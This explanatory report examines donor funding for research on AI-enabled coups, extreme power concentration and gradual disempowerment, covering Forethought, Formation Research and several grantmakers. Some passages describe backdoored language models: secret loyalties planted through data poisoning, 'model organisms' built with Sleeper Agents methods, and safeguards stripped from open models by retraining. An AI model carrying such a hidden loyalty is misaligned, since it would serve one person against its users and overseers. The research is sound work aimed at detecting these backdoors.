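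The Freedom panel's large total may be due more to Tallinn's trust in particular people than to a new interest in freedom. The panel consisted of Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and an anonymous third person, and Tallinn could give more money to recommenders whose judgment he valued, whatever they chose to fund. His own priorities also guide every track. Liron Shapira, a podcaster and Main Track recommender in the next round, says in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that Tallinn's first priority is reducing the risk of extinction from AI. One of the measures on Tallinn's list, a global off switch for AI, would give considerable power to whoever controlled it.

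### Did the tracks find new kinds of grantee?

The tracks were already running in 2024, so comparing that year with 2025 shows how they developed but not what the fund looked like without them. The 2024 figures come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Recommended by | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel | $11.78 million | 62% | $14.97 million | 44% |
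| Freedom panel | $3.29 million | 17% | $13.99 million | 41% |
| Fairness panel | $2.26 million | 12% | $1.8 million | 5% |
| Average of all recommenders | $1.69 million | 9% | $3.58 million | 10% |

In its first year, the Fairness panel brought in new kinds of grantee. It put 93% of its money into nine groups that neither of the other panels recommended funding. Most of the nine, which included laboratories at Berkeley, Brown and the University of Rhode Island, were far outside the usual circle of AI safety organisations. Few seem to have worked mainly on concentrated power. The work of Foxglove, a British legal group that takes governments and technology companies to court, is close to the track's objective of resisting monopolies. Foxglove received $5,000, the smallest recommendation of the round.

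None of those nine groups appears on the fund's 2025 list. That year, only 28% of the Fairness panel's money went to groups that the other two panels did not fund. Most of the rest went to familiar AI governance and safety organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The panel's membership had at least partly changed by then, and in 2025 it included the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose research is close to the argument for gradual disempowerment, but the panel had little money to allocate.

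The Freedom panel at first funded a more unusual mix of organisations. In 2024 it supported *Palladium*, a political magazine, and the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws and so fits the objective on self-governing territories. It also provided most of the AI Futures Project's grant that year, but the Main panel became the project's chief supporter the following year. In 2025, about 59% of the Freedom panel's money went to organisations that the fund had also supported in 2024.

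The Fairness Track widened the fund's range of grants for a year, while the Freedom Track increasingly supported organisations the fund already knew. Neither track brought in a group of new organisations devoted to preventing coups, partly because very few such organisations existed.

The tracks also do not appear to have increased the fund's total giving. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund's two rounds in 2023 came to about $42 million, more than the main round in either of the next two years.

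### The 2026 round

In 2026, freedom and fairness are still tracks within the fund's Main Round. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists a budget of $2 million to $4 million for each, the same as in 2025, and $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track. The fund has added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", also with $2 million to $4 million each.

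The last of these is more closely related to gradual disempowerment than either track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund worries that AI could entirely replace humanity, and wants to fund research to help people keep pace with it economically, mainly by making them more intelligent. According to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people who remained useful would keep some of their bargaining power. But AI might replace most workers long before the technology to enhance intelligence was ready, and if only rich people could afford it, they would gain power over everyone else. The round is also poorly suited to political remedies, such as taxes on AI companies or stronger courts.

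The fund planned to announce the Main Round's recommendations in September 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early October. It expects results from the three separate rounds by the end of November. In 2025 the Freedom panel allocated three and a half times the upper end of its budget range, so the budgets are a weak guide to what the tracks will receive.

Recommenders also had very little time for each application. Mowshowitz reports that there were more than 200 applications and the fund expected each recommender to work about 30 hours. That allows at most nine minutes per application, even if none of the time went to meetings. He worked longer than expected, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time, but he remains positive about the process overall. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another recommender from the same round guesses that its decisions achieve more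 than half the value a better system could get from the same budget.

Such haste probably favours organisations that recommenders already know, such as well-known alignment groups. A constitutional lawyer with a plan to stop AI-enabled coups has to explain both her background and the problem.

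## The people and organisations funded to do the work

Forethought, the research group behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, appears to be the best-funded organisation that has seizures of power by people as one of its main subjects. Formation Research works only on lock-in and power concentration, and its known grants add up to about a week of Forethought's costs. Many people in this small field have worked with, employed or advised one another, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom that the risks matter.

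### Forethought

Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and helped found effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety money comes. Dalton had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. For legal and administrative purposes, they built on an older organisation, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and wound down its programmes.

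Forethought's Tom Davidson says he was previously a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. At Open Philanthropy, he and Lukas Finnveden, another author of the coups paper, were on a team that investigated big questions about AI. Forethought's founders named that team as one of their models. Two of the paper's three authors had thus worked for a donor before they wrote it, though largely on when advanced AI would arrive and what would follow.

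When Forethought announced itself in March 2025, it had about a year's funding from two wealthy donors it did not name, and it wanted another $1 million to $2 million. Around the end of 2025, it reported on Manifund that it had raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $103,000 equals about 2% of that amount. This fits the guess that the Freedom panel gave so little because Forethought already had other backers, although Forethought was still asking for money.

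Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sets out two plans for 2026.

| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Staff, counted as full-time posts | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| Budget per post | About $317,000 | About $318,000 |
| New money needed to last until June 2027 | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |

The cost per post is high partly because the budget also covers programmes and overheads. Forethought's *About us* page now lists 14 people, which is between the two plans, so the group has probably completed some of its expansion.

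Coefficient Giving and Longview both assessed Forethought and recommended it to donors they advise. But Good Ventures, the source of most of Coefficient Giving's money, did not take up the recommendation. Forethought's director writes in *Forethought has room for more funding* that Coefficient Giving had recently checked with Good Ventures and learned that Forethought was not a good fit for its "specific preferences at the moment". He did not know why. Good Ventures' grants are therefore an incomplete record of which groups Coefficient Giving's staff think are worth funding.

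Forethought's director asked donors for fairly unrestricted support and warned that the group's focus might change, so a donation doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of research on coups. Follow-up work on coups is one of five research topics planned for 2026. The others are the character of AI systems, how to reach a very good future rather than merely survive, possible deals between people and AI systems, and the governance of space. MATS's *Forethought*, a page for trainees who want a mentor, lists power concentration as one of six topics. Another is acausal trade, the idea that agents could cooperate without communicating.

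On his personal website, Tom Davidson names AI-enabled coups as one of his two recent themes. Forethought's site lists 20 articles with his name on them, dated from March 2025 to October 2026. Judging by their titles, twelve are about how fast AI or AI-run industry could accelerate. Only two are plainly about concentrated power: the coups paper and an article on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Another is about data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data and is one way to plant a secret loyalty.

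Forethought does more work on power concentration than the titles show. Its research on AI character includes how AI systems should respond to people who want help gaining power. Its head of strategic initiatives, Stefan Torges, currently focuses on putting the coup research into practice, according to Forethought's *Donate*. It seems reasonable to guess that a fifth to two-fifths of the baseline budget goes to power concentration, which would be between $820,000 and $1.64 million in 2026.

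Forethought does some of that practical work with AI companies. Their security teams mostly try to stop thieves from copying a model, and Forethought wants them to protect its integrity as well, so that nobody can secretly alter it. A system designed to catch thieves might not notice an executive retraining a model to favour himself. Forethought also helps technical researchers look for ways to detect secret loyalties. It plans to hand its work on the command of autonomous weapons to organisations better placed to do it.

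Gradual disempowerment gets less attention. When Forethought launched, a member of the team said it was in scope, and that Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, had spoken at a seminar there. Davidson was fairly worried about it. The team member was less convinced, partly because people would probably see bad outcomes coming and act to prevent them, especially with AI's help. To the team member, the more likely outcomes also seemed more alien than bad, and any bad ones would be very hard to avert. A critic answered that seeing the outcomes coming wouldn't be enough, because each company or country that held back would lose to rivals that didn't.

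The same team member thought that anyone who took the risk seriously should be keener on a single multinational project to build advanced AI, because it would reduce competition. But it would also give its leaders exclusive access to the best systems, which Forethought's own paper gives as one of three conditions for a coup. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a series of articles from January 2026 on international projects of this kind, including one on AI and world government written with Rose Hadshar. A donor who wants to reduce both risks has to decide which is worse, and the team member was very unsure whether a single project would be better.

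Forethought also invited anybody who wanted to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration or AI-enabled coups to get in touch, even without a project in mind. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* was open until 1 February 2026. Forethought could offer consulting contracts, seed funding or introductions to donors, and could find a fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that holds money for a project with no legal form of its own). It hoped to hear from experts in fields including national security, information security, antitrust and the decline of democracies.

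The offer made Forethought a small funder as well as a grantee. Its donors' money could go to people the donors had never assessed, and such payments would be easy to miss in public grant records. Forethought did not state a budget for the offer and does not appear to have published the results.

### Formation Research

Alfie Lamerton started Formation Research in 2024 to work on lock-in. *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, his appeal for a year's funding, gives two examples of the danger: an AI system that gains control of humanity and pursues its own goal, and a dictator who uses AI to live longer and watch everybody. His project therefore covered both misalignment and power concentration at first. The only funding he reported for it was £4,000 from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses.

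His plans for the year were to publish the probability of lock-in by a given date, write a set of tests for language models, and get the British government to name lock-in as a key risk. He thought no other organisation was working on lock-in.

Lamerton later chose a much narrower topic. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, he recalls that Forethought was doing the conceptual work he had planned, "but much better and faster than me". After hearing Davidson describe AI-enabled coups in an interview, he proposed an experiment using the methods of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of backdoors in language models, but with loyalty to a person as the hidden behaviour.

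When Lamerton visited Forethought, its staff said they were looking for somebody to do technical work on secret loyalties, and he had already started a six-week pilot. They introduced him to Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, who helped him continue after the pilot. A few months later the team had what Lamerton calls the first "model organisms" of secret loyalty, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Investigators can use them to test whether they can find a loyalty that a colleague has planted. If they can't, they are unlikely to find one that a company has worked to hide.

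The Future of Life Institute's grant page *Formation Research* (July 2025) lists $80,300 for the group, a sum that might pay one researcher for a year. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton* describes the group as a startup focused on lock-in and power concentration, so nearly all of the grant should count as funding for work on these risks. Lamerton is hiring and expects to keep working on secret loyalties for another 6 to 12 months, after which he may audit models for companies and governments.

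Formation Research is an example of how a small, early grant can help a newcomer to this field, and of how much newcomers depend on people already in it. A £4,000 grant from BlueDot Impact helped Lamerton get started, and he was then available when Forethought needed him. Forethought supplied the idea and the introductions.

### ACS Research and the Institute for Law & AI

Neither of these groups was founded because a donor was interested in power concentration or gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded ACS Research in Prague in 2022 to study how groups of people and AI systems behave together. *Gradual Disempowerment* grew out of that research, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made its much larger recommendation in the year the paper came out.

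Most of Kulveit's co-authors worked elsewhere. David Duvenaud and David Krueger are professors in Toronto and Montreal, Deger Turan runs the forecasting site Metaculus, and Nora Ammann works for ARIA, the British research agency. Universities and a government thus paid for some of the work on the paper. A count of philanthropic grants for gradual disempowerment would leave out their contribution and overstate how much work on the subject depends on donors.

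The Institute for Law & AI began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, a group of lawyers with roots in effective altruism. Its work bears on power concentration through the idea of law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe, now at the institute, set out in a series of posts in 2022. He proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as a human clerk can. An automated army designed this way would be far less useful to a president trying to stay in power after losing an election.

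Longview made law-following AI one of its twelve priority areas four years later, so the donor adopted an idea lawyers had already developed. But the institute also works on AI regulation and other legal questions that have little to do with coups, so a grant for its general costs would count as adjacent, while one for research on whether military AI should obey unlawful orders would count as direct.

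### A ranking and a head count

80,000 Hours ranks problems to help people choose careers, and donors read the list too. It looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. It counts about 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, and tens on each of many other risks. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on power concentration caused by AI, and fewer who did so full time. Forethought's 14 staff could be a large part of that total, though most also work on other subjects.

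Head counts this low strongly affect how a problem ranks. If each doubling of the people working on a problem solves the same share of it, the good that one more person does is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. With 1,000 people on alignment and 40 on power concentration, an extra person would do equal good in either field if power concentration were 4% as important as alignment. With 400 people on power concentration, it would have to be 40% as important. Real problems don't follow such a neat rule, and 40 people may be too few to make any progress, but the example shows why a problem can rank high just because few people work on it, and drop as more join.

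In a comment on Hadshar's announcement of her problem profile, an employee of Coefficient Giving wrote that this risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027. The employee's team pays people to change careers, and the comment invited applications from anyone with a plan. This is one person's opinion, but the invitation shows that Coefficient Giving had money available for the subject even without a funding call that named it.

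80,000 Hours changed its ranking of the world's most pressing problems in June 2025. Risks from AI had been the top entry since 2016, with an accompanying article mostly about misalignment. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new profile on "AI-enabled power grabs", ranked near the top. The profile replaced an entry on "stable totalitarianism", which had ranked lower as an emerging challenge. The staff wanted to concentrate on the most urgent scenarios, and to include those in which a small group gains dangerous control without creating a totalitarian state. They listed gradual disempowerment, which they had already written about, among the emerging problems they considered more speculative.

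"Extreme power concentration" was second on the list by January 2026, when Small Wars Journal (2026), an American publication about irregular warfare, reprinted it. Power-seeking AI systems were first, engineered pandemics third, and the emerging challenges, as a group, fourth.

80,000 Hours said that power grabs were so neglected that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover. It also said they might turn out to be less pressing than they looked, or add little risk if people dealt properly with the other problems on the list. Hadshar advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field is so new and a badly executed plan could backfire. Her advice, which the ranking doesn't include, is also a reason for donors to fund the field more slowly than its rank suggests.

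Forethought says 80,000 Hours told it that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. This is easy to believe, because the two organisations are closely linked. Hadshar first published the profile in April 2025, the same month as the coups paper she co-wrote, and now works at Forethought. MacAskill co-founded both organisations. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside Forethought's circle had checked its argument and agreed.

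### Asking the field's leaders

Few surveys seem to ask AI safety researchers about these risks. The most useful one comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism organises for leaders in the field. In February the organisers asked participants whether people working on extinction and similar risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

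| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Human takeover using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the future very good, beyond merely surviving | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59, 43 (73%) wanted more resources for preventing human takeovers. Those who saw an even chance of AI that could do nearly every job by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while the others leaned towards spending less. The published account does not discuss gradual disempowerment as a separate problem. The participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" before 2100 was 25%, but that figure includes AI takeovers.

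The question was about changes from current spending, so the answers don't show that these leaders think a human takeover is more likely than an AI one. Someone who thought misalignment was ten times as dangerous as power concentration could still want the next dollar to go to power concentration if misalignment already received fifty times as much money.

A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and that the reading list included widely read memos by prominent people arguing for more work on human takeovers. The critic also thought the question was ambiguous, because some participants may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if they had, the critic is right about the selection, so the survey is better evidence of what one influential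 group of leaders wants than of what AI safety researchers in general think. But many donors take advice from people like these, so the 73% majority could still affect where money goes.

### Who persuaded whom

The Future of Life Institute has the best claim to have moved first, because it opened its call on power concentration in 2024, before either of the main papers came out. But the call added money to a field that was already forming without it. By then, Forethought was starting up with its two private donors, Lamerton was developing his project, and Kulveit's group was two years old.

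In the other cases, donors mostly funded people with broad remits, who then developed the arguments themselves. Open Philanthropy hired Davidson to think about AI in general. Forethought's first donors backed a group meant to study the most important questions it could find, and the group came to include coups among them. After the paper appeared, 80,000 Hours changed its ranking, Lamerton changed his plans, and Longview published a call with very similar concerns. This sequence suggests that researchers persuaded donors and advisers, although donors had funded the researchers while they developed their arguments.

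The persuasion was mostly among acquaintances. Hadshar thanked Davidson and Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, for comments on her profile. A Longview programme officer and Joe Carlsmith, a former colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, are among those who recommend Forethought on its fundraising page. But *The Intelligence Curse* and work by Kulveit's group raised related worries within a few months of Forethought, using different arguments. Their writers belong to the same wider community, but the basic concern probably did not come from Forethought alone.

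80,000 Hours ranks power concentration second, Longview has a call for it, Coefficient Giving recommends Forethought, and 73% of leaders in a survey want more work on human takeovers. Donors should give these endorsements much less weight than four independent opinions, because Forethought's research influenced the ranking and is reflected in the call, and some of the leaders had just read memos that made a similar case. Good Ventures, the one funder known to have turned Forethought down, has not explained why.

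## What the grant records show

Public records for 2025 show about $554,000 in grants of known size plainly for work on power concentration, all from the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave roughly $500 million to AI safety that year. Even counting looser matches, including everything Forethought raised, the identifiable total is less than 2% of that $500 million. The true share could be higher, because Coefficient Giving and Longview gave most of that money and reveal little about what many of their grants were for.

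### Rules for sorting grants

A grant counts as direct here if its stated purpose is to tackle extreme power concentration, gradual disempowerment, or a route to either, such as AI-enabled coups, autocratic capture, secret loyalties or lock-in. Adjacent grants have another main purpose but could also reduce these risks, and all remaining grants are "other". A donor's spending on these risks is at least its total for direct grants and at most its total for direct and adjacent grants combined.

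Real grants raise a few awkward cases, which need rules of their own:

- General support counts as direct only if the recipient works mainly on these risks. If they are one of its several subjects, the grant is adjacent.
- A grant isn't direct just because the funder's programme has "power concentration" in its title.
- A matching word isn't enough, since funders often use "disempowerment" for a takeover by misaligned AI.
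- A grant with no description adds nothing to the lower bound, but counts in full towards the upper one.

One award in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*, a list of the institute's other awards, is a good test of the rule about words. It supports "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project run by an institute concerned with marriage and children's well-being. The project aims to make AI development protect human and family interests in general, so it is "other", even though "pro-human" might sound like a response to gradual disempowerment. HITRECORD, which makes films and television projects, received an award to help the public understand the risks of AI, and that award is also "other".

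Even with these rules, two careful people would sort some grants differently, so it's worth checking how much the totals change when a doubtful grant moves from one class to another.

### The Future of Life Institute's 13 awards

The Future of Life Institute described nine of the 13 projects it funded under its call on power concentration. It published the amounts separately in individual grant records dated July 2025, including *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025), *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), *CalMatters* (2025) and *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025). The largest award by far is in *OpenMined Foundation* (2025).

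| Recipient | Project | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | A system that lets data owners charge AI companies | $1,661,750 | Adjacent |
| CalMatters and The Markup | Journalism on who controls AI, with data on lobbying | $350,000 | Adjacent |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain political and military power | $315,975 | Direct |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Guidance on national security in antitrust cases about AI | $242,981 | Adjacent |
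| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | An index of authoritarian AI risk | $157,565 | Direct |
| Formation Research | Forecasts and tests of lock-in | $80,300 | Direct |
| Not named | A study of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance | Unclear | Direct |
| Center for AI Safety | Safeguards that users cannot strip from open models | Unclear | Adjacent |
| Mila | Simulations to test defences against AI manipulation | Unclear | Adjacent |

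The Cambridge index is the clearest case of a direct grant. The team plans to measure how AI helps to concentrate power under every type of government, including mature democracies, and to document its role in the slide towards autocracy. An index limited to existing dictatorships would miss a democracy whose president was automating the army.

The surveillance study will combine a review of published research with expert interviews, drawing on work about terrorism, security and emergency powers. Its researchers want to map the most likely ways AI could concentrate power and find weak points in the laws that are supposed to prevent this. Emergency powers seem a good place to look, since a leader who wants to watch everybody may find it easier to stretch an existing law than to pass a new one.

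Formation Research proposed to build a model to forecast how likely different kinds of lock-in are, and a benchmark to measure how much an AI system adds to the risk. Its founder has since turned to work on secret loyalties, so the description may not match what the group did with the money, although work on either subject would count as direct.

The two journalism grants are harder to classify. Reporters at the Bulletin will investigate how AI developers gain power over politics, information and military systems. Those cover much of what somebody would need to control a country, so this grant is closer to extreme concentration of power. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, and The Markup will also investigate who controls AI, but part of their grant pays for tools that track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Nearly every large industry lobbies, so their grant is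 closer to ordinary corporate influence, though the two categories are hard to tell apart.

Some of the adjacent projects could have mixed effects. American agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission lack good guidance on weighing national security in antitrust cases against AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology will write some with the Institute for Law & AI. Officials who follow it might break up a dominant company because it is dangerous for one firm to hold so much military technology, or leave it alone because the company keeps the country ahead of its rivals.

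The Center for AI Safety will use its award to create its own call for proposals on safeguards for models that anyone can download. Such models could spread power more widely, but users can currently remove their safeguards with a little further training. A model that resisted this would be safer to release, but if its developer had planted a secret loyalty in it, the loyalty might also be harder to remove. The same dollars could also be counted twice, once as the institute's grant and again as the center's.

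Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, will simulate social settings such as online discussion before an election, and test defences against AI systems that try to sway it. OpenMined's project is less closely related to the subject. At present, a newspaper whose archive AI companies want can sue them, block them or let them take the articles for free. With OpenMined's system, the newspaper would keep the archive on its own computers, process each question there and collect a payment for every answer. AI companies would have to share some of their income with the people whose work they depend on. That could slow the concentration of wealth a little, but it would not prevent a general from seizing power with an army of robots.

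None of the nine descriptions is about gradual disempowerment. OpenMined's comes closest, because the work it describes would give some people a source of income and bargaining power other than their labour.

### Counting projects and counting money

Four of the nine described projects (44%) are direct. Their share of the money looks much smaller. Six of the nine have a known recipient and amount.

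| Class | Projects | Share | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 50% | $553,840 | 20% |
| Adjacent | 3 | 50% | $2,254,731 | 80% |
| Total | 6 | 100% | $2,808,571 | 100% |

OpenMined accounts for most of the difference, because it received 59% of the money in the table. Without it, direct grants would make up $553,840 of $1,146,821, or 48%, which is close to their share of the projects. OpenMined's award was more than three times $500,000, the top of the range the institute had told applicants to expect. Formation Research received less than the bottom of that range.

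Counting projects gives a better idea than counting money of how many approaches the institute wanted to try. A journalist or a lawyer mostly needs a salary, whereas OpenMined has to build working software, so a donor who cared equally about both would still spend more on the software. Counting money is better for comparing the programme with the rest of AI safety, since each dollar could have gone to the same alternatives.

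The direct share also depends heavily on how we classify the two journalism grants. Counting CalMatters as direct would raise it from 20% to 32% of the money, while counting the Bulletin as adjacent would lower it to 8%. All three figures are under a third, even though the whole programme was supposed to be about power concentration.

The unnamed surveillance study could also raise the share. It may be the project listed at $350,000 in a grant record titled *Peace Research and Education Program*. If so, direct grants make up four of the seven projects and $903,840 of the $3,158,571, or 29% of the money.

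The institute's programme page does not give a total for all 13 awards. The institute offered up to $4 million in its call, but a wiki that tracks grants lists a total of $5.64 million. The wiki's figure for OpenMined, $1.66 million, matches the institute's record, which makes the wiki's total more credible but does not confirm it. The identified direct grants would be 14% of a $4 million programme and 10% of a $5.64 million one. The institute also told applicants that it would approve longer projects one year at a time, so some of these sums may grow through renewals.

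The upper bound for the programme is 100%, because every project the institute described is at least adjacent to these risks, and this bound counts the undescribed projects in full. Between a tenth and all of the money therefore went to these risks, depending on how broadly one defines them. The low figure better reflects how much the programme spent on preventing people from seizing lasting control. The high figure is closer to the institute's own view of the spending, since the institute defined power broadly enough to include control over information and wealth.

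A year later, the institute made another adjacent grant outside the programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) lists $487,000 for reporting on threats from AI to society and security, with a focus on dealings between big technology companies and governments. That is more than the combined total for the three confirmed direct recipients if the Bulletin is excluded. Longview asked for work on the same dealings in its 2026 call, but the Bureau's project also covers ethical risks and other threats from AI, so the grant isn't direct.

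### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving's spending on these risks is much harder to determine. Its public records show no obvious direct grant from 2023 to 2026, so the lower bound on its spending is $0. This is weak evidence that it made none, because its grant titles often barely describe the work.

A list of AI grants that Open Philanthropy published in mid-2025 has several examples:

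| Grant | Amount | How it might relate to these risks |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)" | $3,600,000 | Could include evidence on AI replacing workers |
| MATS Research, "AI Safety Research Expenses" | $660,000 | Could pay for a trainee's project on coups |
| Training for Good, operating costs and a fellowship in EU technology policy | $461,069 | Fellows could later work on limits to government AI |
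| ML4Good, "AI Safety Bootcamps" | $140,382 | Probably none |

A search for words such as "coup" or "authoritarian" would find none of these titles, even if some of the grants fund work on power concentration. For example, Forethought offers to mentor MATS trainees on power concentration, so part of the $660,000 MATS grant could support such work, but the grant's title doesn't show whether any of it does.

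It is even harder to tell what general support grants fund. According to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 over two years to that think tank in 2025. The grant description mentions AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance. It would be accurate whether or not the think tank used the money to study how to stop a president from misusing military AI. Under the rules above, the grant is adjacent at most, so it adds nothing to the lower bound.

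But if the think tank spent 5% of the grant on power concentration, that would be about $576,000, slightly more than all the direct grants identified at the Future of Life Institute. A few large general grants like this one could provide more money for work on the subject than a dedicated programme.

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants may also be missing from the public list. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of funders, counts 226 public grants totaling about $400 million from two Coefficient Giving funds in 2025. Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, worth $157 million. If the two counts covered the same grants, about 25 would remain for policy, training and everything else, and they would average nearly $10 million each. The list above includes far smaller grants. Most likely, some of the technical grants aren't public, or the two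 counts define a grant differently.

The upper bound depends on which grants count as adjacent. Research on detecting hidden goals in AI models should count, but research that only makes models more obedient should not. Counting all technical safety research would make $157 million of the $400 million adjacent, or 39%. The actual share from technical research must be smaller, but policy grants such as the think tank's would add to the adjacent total.

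We can't tell much about how Coefficient Giving ranks these risks from an estimate of between 0% and about 39%. But the funder is so large that giving 1% of its public AI total to power concentration in 2025 would have meant $4 million, as much as the Future of Life Institute offered for its entire programme.

### Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund

Longview does not appear to publish a list of its individual grants. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Most of this came from wealthy donors acting on Longview's recommendations, and the rest from funds that Longview runs. A grant made on Longview's advice may be listed in the donor's records or not listed at all.

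*Forethought has room for more funding* notes that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both recommended Forethought to donors, but neither recommendation would appear as a grant from the organisation that made it. If a donor advised by Longview gave Forethought $500,000, Longview's public records would not show the gift or Longview's part in it.

Forethought raised $5.2 million in the twelve months to about the end of 2025. If a fifth to two-fifths of that went to power concentration, the subject received between $1.04 million and $2.08 million. This amount could exceed the confirmed total, and it is roughly two to four times the direct grants identified at the Future of Life Institute. Most of it came from people and institutions whose payments are hard to trace.

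The Long-Term Future Fund was a more likely source of small direct grants, because it often supported individuals with unusual ideas. But according to the bulletin, the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time, and the figure of about $3 million for its 2025 grants is a guess. Even the fund's more detailed reports left out some grantees. A reader commenting on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* mentioned 52 grantees who might not want their grants made public.

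Small grants would hardly change these risks' share of overall funding. The fund's average grant over its lifetime was less than $43,000, going by totals from EA Funds. Five direct grants of average size in 2025 would come to about $213,000. That would be 7% of the fund's giving that year, enough to make it look quite committed to these risks, but only 0.04% of what the four funders gave together.

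The Transformative AI Fund, its successor, will be able to make similar grants, and EA Funds says that they rarely exceed $300,000.

### The shares for 2025

Most of the figures needed for a comparison are estimates. The bulletin's compiler built the totals from public lists, staff posts and guesses, and warns that some money is counted twice, for example when one funder gives to another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total is exact, but includes a few million dollars for work outside AI.

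| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Lower bound | What a broader count would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | $0 | Up to 39% if all technical safety research is adjacent |
| Longview | About $60 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million | $0 | 2.4% for two relevant research groups; 45% by applicants' own labels |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million | Unknown | Unknown |
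| Future of Life Institute, six awards | $2.81 million | $553,840 (20%) | The other 80% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a lower bound of $0 because it gives almost entirely general support, and neither ACS Research nor Forethought works mainly on these risks. This understates support for ACS's work, which the rules class as adjacent. ACS's share of the fund's main round grew from 0.3% in 2024 ($64,000 of $19.02 million) to 2.1% in 2025 ($706,000 of $34.33 million), the year it published *Gradual Disempowerment*. This is the clearest growth in any funder's records for work connected with gradual disempowerment. The 45% figure includes much ordinary alignment work.

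The five totals add up to about $500 million, and the confirmed direct grants were 0.11% of that. Including the $350,000 that may belong to the surveillance study raises the share to 0.18%.

A broader count includes the direct grants plus the Future of Life Institute's three adjacent awards, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to ACS, and everything Forethought raised.

| Money counted | Amount |
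|---|---|
| Six awards from the Future of Life Institute | $2.81 million |
| ACS Research, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.71 million |
| All of Forethought's income over about twelve months | $5.2 million |
| Total | $8.72 million |

This total is 1.7% of the total for all donors, which is about $505 million including Forethought's funding. It treats Forethought's research on space governance and OpenMined's payment system as entirely about power concentration, so it is a high estimate of what these recipients spent on the subject. It leaves out everyone whose funding is hidden in general support or private gifts.

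Hidden spending would have to be large to change the conclusion. For these risks to have received 10% of the $500 million, donors would have had to spend about $41 million more on them. That is more than two-thirds of everything Longview directed to AI safety in 2025, or nearly four grants as big as the one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It seems unlikely that such a small field could have received so much without leaving more traces. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on power concentration, and $41 million would pay for about 130 posts at Forethought's cost per post. A hidden $5 million is much more plausible, and would still leave these risks with under 3% of the total.

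The table also leaves out some donors. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit once called Polaris Ventures, gave about $30 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and preventing the misuse of AI is one of its three main concerns within AI safety. Misuse can mean a dictator's surveillance or a terrorist's biological weapon, and the bulletin gives no count of Macroscopic's grants. If Macroscopic had spent a third of its money on power concentration, it would have given more to the subject than everyone in the table combined.

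### Changes from year to year

No direct grant with a known amount can be confirmed for 2023 or 2024. The Future of Life Institute opened its call in 2024 but published its grant records in July 2025, so all of its awards appear under 2025 in this count, although some recipients may have received their money earlier.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants show how quickly older work was expanding at the same time.

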